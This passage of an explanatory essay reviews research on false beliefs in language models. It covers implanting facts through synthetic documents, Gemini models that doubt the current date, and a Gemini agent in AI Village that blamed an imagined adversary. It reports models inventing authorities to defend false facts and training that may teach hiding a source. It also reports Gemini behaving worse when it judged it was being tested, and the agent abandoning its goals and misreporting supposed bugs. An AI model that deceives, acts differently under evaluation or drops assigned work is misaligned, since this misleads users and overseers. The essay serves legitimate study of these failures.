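The trained models also defended their false facts by making things up. One had a prompt saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a questioner pointed out that Apple's own history says it was founded in California in 1976, the model claimed that a rebranding in 2006 had misled people. Another model invented authorities to support its false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. People with Capgras delusion do something similar when they point to nonexistent differences in a relative's appearance. But the models had trained on thousands of documents full of invented authorities, so they may have learned to write this way whether or not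 they believed anything.

The beliefs were also less stable than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. After a user objected twice, the model still asserted the fact in 47 per cent of conversations. Sutradhar and Roger raised this to 55 per cent by rewarding the model for relying on a fact without citing the prompt. They warn that this reward could teach a model to hide its source without making it believe the fact more deeply.

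They therefore also examined the network's activity, using a method that translates it into the words the model is closest to producing. When the original model finished reading a false fact, words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared far more often than after a true one (an average of 0.53 such words in the top ten, against 0.007). In the trained model, the averages were almost equal, at 0.013 and 0.010. However, the training also reduced this reaction to false statements outside the markers, from 1.74 to about 0.3 in a separate set. The model seems to have become less sensitive to falsehood in general, a wider change than the researchers intended.

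### What else the training changed

Models trained without the tag and the web pages brought up the subject of their false fact when it was irrelevant. In one experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the false fact concerned the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, and a model trained on it could mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Using the tag and the web pages greatly reduced such remarks but did not eliminate them.

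Sutradhar and Roger also found that training models to believe one false fact tended to make them rate invented things as more likely to be real. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". The original model gave the invented things a 0.8 per cent probability of being real. The average was 34 per cent across 25 models that had each learned a single false fact from synthetic documents, and the figure was 12 per cent for the model trained to believe facts in its prompt.

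This may be because the documents presented many invented people and institutions as real, so the models learned to trust unfamiliar names. The result looks like the general fault that two-factor theorists propose, but this explanation is simpler and fits the other results better. The models with one false fact gave well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, only a 6 per cent probability of being real, and they recognised real things as well as before.

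Models often kept their general abilities after being trained on false facts. Sutradhar and Roger found no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, but Apollo Research found some loss on tests of knowledge and of following instructions. Between 2 and 10 per cent of the answers from one model it trained, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish, while another, Kimi K2.5, had almost no such problem. The cause is probably the order of training, because training on raw documents can make an assistant lose the ability to end an answer. A researcher who commented on the post trains models on the documents first and on assistant behaviour afterwards, and reports no loss of ability.

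### Beliefs that spread from everyday reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to implant beliefs with much wider consequences than a false belief about gravity or cakes. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

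The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. It covered topics that were not in the training, such as how to cope with a setback or explain a failure. The share of replies that expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent.

A gloomier or more cheerful tone would not fully explain this, because it should have increased all three beliefs with that tone equally. The trained belief accounted for about half of the replies with the same tone, rather than the third expected from an equal split. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased replies expressing worthlessness even more than replies expressing unlovability.

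The belief also affected how often the models used their knowledge. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even on questions they could answer correctly.

It is debatable whether these models believed that they were incapable or had learned to play an insecure character. The change persisted when the researchers assigned them a different role, which counts against a superficial performance. It also affected the models' judgements about other people, including someone who never appeared in the training, so they had learned something broader than a belief about themselves. The size of the shift depended on how the reactions were presented. In one Llama model, it was 22 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, but 11 when the same sentences were examples on a therapy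 worksheet.

### Larger models

Yudkowsky expected that an AI trained to believe a false sum would stop believing it as the AI became more capable. Tests on models of different sizes have so far found no such trend for other kinds of falsehood. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones did. Among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable they tested, the largest showed the strongest belief.

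Wu and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. The shift in the last column is the average rise in replies that expressed the trained belief.

| Model family | Parameters, in billions | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3, 8 and 70 | 16.9, 23.3 and 23.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 8 and 14 | 14.4, 19.4 and 19.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 and 27 | 20.0 and 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 | About 4, and 31 | 17.8 and 23.1 |

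The smallest model in a family usually shifted its beliefs least, and beyond about 8 billion parameters size made little difference. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models might believe false facts more because they learn more from the same training documents. But more capable models may also be better at spotting falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger got a contrary result when they trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B. It relied on the facts in its prompt about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following what it had been given. Its size may not explain the difference, because it also belongs to a newer generation than Qwen3-8B.

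More capable models might also recognise the documents as fabrications. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that they should find this easy, since nothing else in their training data refers to the people and events in such documents, and that they may then learn from the documents differently. The evidence so far is against this second claim. Llama rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic and still came to believe what they said. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining the method before using the method on that model, and it believed the false facts as firmly as it did without the extra training.

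None of these models was specially trained to question its own beliefs. Slocum and colleagues accept that later models might be, which could make implanted facts harder to maintain. But they also think the skill may be useful in too few tasks for training to develop it much.

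## Language models that do not believe the date

Unlike the false facts in those experiments, which researchers chose deliberately, some of Google's Gemini models have acquired a false belief by accident. When they read a document from 2025 or 2026, they conclude that it is fiction, a forecast or part of a test, because its date is later than anything in their training data. This is probably the most closely studied accidental false belief in a language model.

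The day before Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, could not persuade the model that the year was 2025, as Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports. He showed it articles, images and search results, and it accused him of using AI to fake them. It pointed out supposed signs of forgery in real Wikipedia entries and thumbnail pictures. Karpathy then realised he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked things up, accepted the date and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

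Unlike most people with Capgras delusion, the model gave up its belief as soon as it could check the date with the search tool. Its suspicion was also somewhat reasonable, because people often try to trick chatbots, and without the tool its only evidence was a stranger's claim and files the stranger could have forged.

### Real news treated as a hypothetical

Access to search did not always correct the model's belief about the date. Gemini shows users a version of its reasoning before it answers, and some users published examples in which it doubted its search results. In February 2026 one user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The search returned news from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president. The model's reasoning described this as "alternate reality or satire", but it then answered correctly that Pete Hegseth led the department. When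 the same user asked about the leading language models, Gemini took GPT-5.2, which people were already using, for speculation about the future.

The writer of a newsletter about AI had a similar experience in November 2025. The system prompt gave the correct date, but Gemini 3 treated it as part of a fictional scenario and doubted that GPT-5 existed. The model edited the newsletter as asked, without mentioning any of this.

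Currie thought that deluded patients mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Gemini seems to make the opposite mistake, treating true information as something to imagine. Its answers are usually right, perhaps because it answers as if the supposed fiction were true, and that fiction matches the real world.

These traces are weaker evidence than they seem, because users may not be seeing the model's actual reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning in its own style. Some of the traces they saw began with what looked like the smaller model restating the role it was meant to play.

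### Where the disbelief comes from

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, ten months before its release, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. Text written before 2025 mentions 2026 mostly in forecasts and fiction, so a rule that anything dated 2026 is made up would have worked well on the model's training data, but it fails once people start using the model. Every language model is used after its training data ends, so a model that understood its own situation would expect the current date to be later than anything in that data.

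The best evidence about the cause comes from *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on 14 June 2026. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers. The team tested for the belief with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model then judged whether the tested model's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that it was 2026.

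The team compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini doubted the date but Olmo did not. To find out why, the team took 10,000 questions from Olmo's data and trained the unfinished Gemini on them several times, changing only the answers. The new model doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team also tried answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. In each case, the new model's tendency to doubt the date roughly followed that of the model that wrote its answers, but was always weaker.

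All these versions of Gemini began with the same ignorance of 2026, so ignorance alone cannot cause the disbelief. Two-factor theorists argue in the same way from the four patients who lacked the normal response to familiar faces but had no delusion. The argument is stronger here because the researchers changed only the answers. The answers may have taught the model a bad habit about dates without damaging a general ability to evaluate beliefs.

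Gemini 3 Flash already had the trait before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This counts against the popular guess that Google had trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that it came to expect them everywhere, since that would most likely have happened during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had reported that versions of two Gemini models without the later stages behaved much like the finished ones on most safety tests. Reinforcement learning could still be responsible indirectly, if an older model learned the habit that way and then wrote some of the answers used to train the new one.

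### Why removing the examples did not work

For 734 of the 10,000 questions, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The team varied the answers to these questions separately from the rest, and also tried leaving the questions out.

| Answers to the 734 questions | Answers to the other questions | Does the new model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
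| Left out | Olmo's | No |
| Left out | Gemini's | Yes |

The contrast between the second and last rows is surprising. Replacing Gemini's answers about dates with Olmo's removed the disbelief, but deleting them had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that models learn the disbelief most strongly from answers about dates, but that it also fits the way Gemini answers everything else, so a model trained on those other answers can still pick it up. The filter may also have missed milder signs of the disbelief in the remaining answers. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

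They do make a third explanation less likely. A model trained on another model's answers can sometimes pick up traits that have no visible connection to the text, but usually only if both models started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with filtering. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report that filtering often had very little effect on traits of Olmo such as a liberal lean or a tendency to use bold type. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reports that Qwen 3.5 9B, a Chinese model, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Conmy trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to about 20,000 questions, after removing the four answers that touched on sensitive Chinese topics.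 The Llama model went from denying about 1 per cent of the facts to denying about 35 per cent. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the figure to about 5 per cent.

In both cases, including good examples on the subject worked much better than leaving it out. Conmy's result also shows that a narrow set of falsehoods can pass from one model to another through text that barely mentions the subject, possibly through general political content in the other answers. It remains unclear whether the Llama model believed the claims or had only learned to make them.

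### Two senses of the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that telling a model the date would only partly remove its disbelief. The researchers measured a model's sense of the current year by asking for it, and also by giving the model phrases such as "In 1960 there", with different years, to see whether it continued with a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "will". The year at which the past form stops being more likely is the current year implied by the model's use of tense.

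When tested indirectly, 13 models that had only been pretrained placed the current year, on average, within about ten months of the end of their training data. Consistent answers to a direct question about the year came later in training. Before fine-tuning, two versions of OLMo 2, whose data ran to 2023, gave answers that varied with the wording and averaged 2011 for one version and 2016 for the other. After supervised fine-tuning, both answered 2023 regardless of the wording.

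The researchers then told models in a system prompt that it was a different year. The stated year changed as intended for 94.6 per cent of the 351 years they tried, but the year implied by verb tense did so for only 1.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the network's weights could change either year, but an edit that changed one did not change the other.

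A model can therefore say it is one year while using grammar that implies it is another. This resembles Lewis's divided beliefs about Princeton. None of the 13 models was a Gemini model, and most were small, so we can only guess that the same division explains Gemini's behaviour. That explanation would fit the newsletter case, in which the system prompt gave the right date and the model worked with it but still thought it was fictional.

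Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes a related problem, in which the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as a prompt stating that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. This should make Gemini use a news report from 2026, but a model could follow the instruction and still believe the report was invented.

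### How far the belief spreads

The most common problem is wasted effort, as the model works out an elaborate hypothetical before giving an ordinary answer. Sometimes the answer is also worse. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user who was converting a website with Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add references about a war, but supplied links that did not exist and explained that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user good, current links. Language models also invent references for other reasons, so Gemini may have only used the date as an excuse.

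The belief also affects which sources the model trusts. A person who wrongly thinks it is 2024 would normally correct the mistake by reading a newspaper. If the model instead takes the date as a sign that the newspaper is satire, it keeps the false belief.

A more worrying consequence is that the model may suspect that everything is a test. The newsletter writer reported that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 per cent. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, mention evaluations in which Gemini behaved worse when it realised it was being tested, because it thought the test was about strategic skill. A model that mistook a real situation for such a test might be less careful with real people.

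However, the two suspicions seem to be partly separate. In Google DeepMind's experiments, 2,327 of the 10,000 questions had an answer that mentioned possibly being in a simulation. Changing those answers affected doubts about the date no more than changing the same number of answers at random would have. Changing the 734 answers that mentioned dates had a far larger effect. So the disbelief has a fairly narrow source in the training data, even if its effects are wider.

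Gemini 3 Pro led many tests of knowledge and reasoning when Google released it, and even users who complained about its disbelief about the date found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Few of those tests depend on what year it is, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had little reason to notice the problem. The same was true of KataGo's mistake about rings of stones.

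### Other models and later versions

It is unclear how specific the trait is to Gemini. Google DeepMind says other models lack it, but in a quick, informal test, a commenter on its post found the trait in two models from Google's open Gemma family and, to almost the same degree, in a Qwen model.

Conmy tested 11 Google models for the trait, including Gemini 3 Flash and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model summarised 64 documents dated 2026, and none of the 704 answers expressed any doubt about the date, although the older models believed it was 2023 or 2024. A model that doubted the date in 5 per cent of its answers would have only about a 4 per cent chance of expressing no doubt in 64 answers. Either the trait was rare in these models or this test did not bring it out. Since the test did not find the trait even in Gemini 3 Flash, the absence of doubt in Gemini 3.5 Flash is not good evidence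 that Google has fixed the problem. Conmy did not test the Pro models, which produced most of the published examples.

### An agent that thought it was under attack

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, developed a false belief that disrupted far more of what it did. It is an agent in AI Village, AI Digest's public experiment in which language models use computers to pursue goals together for months. It joined in April 2025, according to AI Digest's profile of the model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

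The belief grew out of ordinary failures. Gemini often clicked in the wrong place and blamed the software. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who follow the project as outsiders, report that Gemini once led the other agents in spending a week documenting 26 supposed bugs. The project's director told the agents that most of these were their own mistakes, and Gemini accepted this at the time. Gemini also convinced some of the Claude models that the system was broken, so they stopped attempting tasks. At one point the agents agreed, wrongly, that the staff had not spoken to them for two months.

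By 2026 Gemini blamed an intelligent adversary as well as bugs. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini claimed to have "irrefutable proof" that this adversary was working through the system. Gemini had largely stopped working on the project's goals. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini recorded 58 hostile attacks in a week when the agents were supposed to be playing text adventure games.

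On 22 June 2026 the organisers asked the other agents to help. At first Gemini fitted new evidence into its theory. When a web search for firewall tools worked normally, it concluded that its precise wording had got past the adversary's filter. The others urged it to leave the firewall alone and run two simple checks, fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both checks succeeded. Gemini wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and withdrew its claims about an adversary.

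AI Village reports that the recovery took nine minutes. AI Digest's record, which a Claude model wrote and may contain errors, places the retraction about an hour after the request for help. Either way, the recovery was quick for a belief that had lasted weeks, and the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later. Gemini went back to pursuing its goals but was no better at them. It kept misclicking and again blamed bugs.

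In the terms used for Capgras delusion, the misleading signal continued after the belief had gone. The checks may have worked because they tested the specific claim that something was blocking the network, much as the inscribed ring tested a specific claim for MF. Nobody seems to have persuaded Gemini to run them earlier.

The two beliefs also differ in where they are stored. AI Village's agents carry notes forward, so a false theory or a correction can build up in them from week to week. Gemini 3's doubts about the date come from its training. Karpathy could talk the model out of them in one conversation with the help of a search tool, but the next conversation would start with the same weights and the same doubts.
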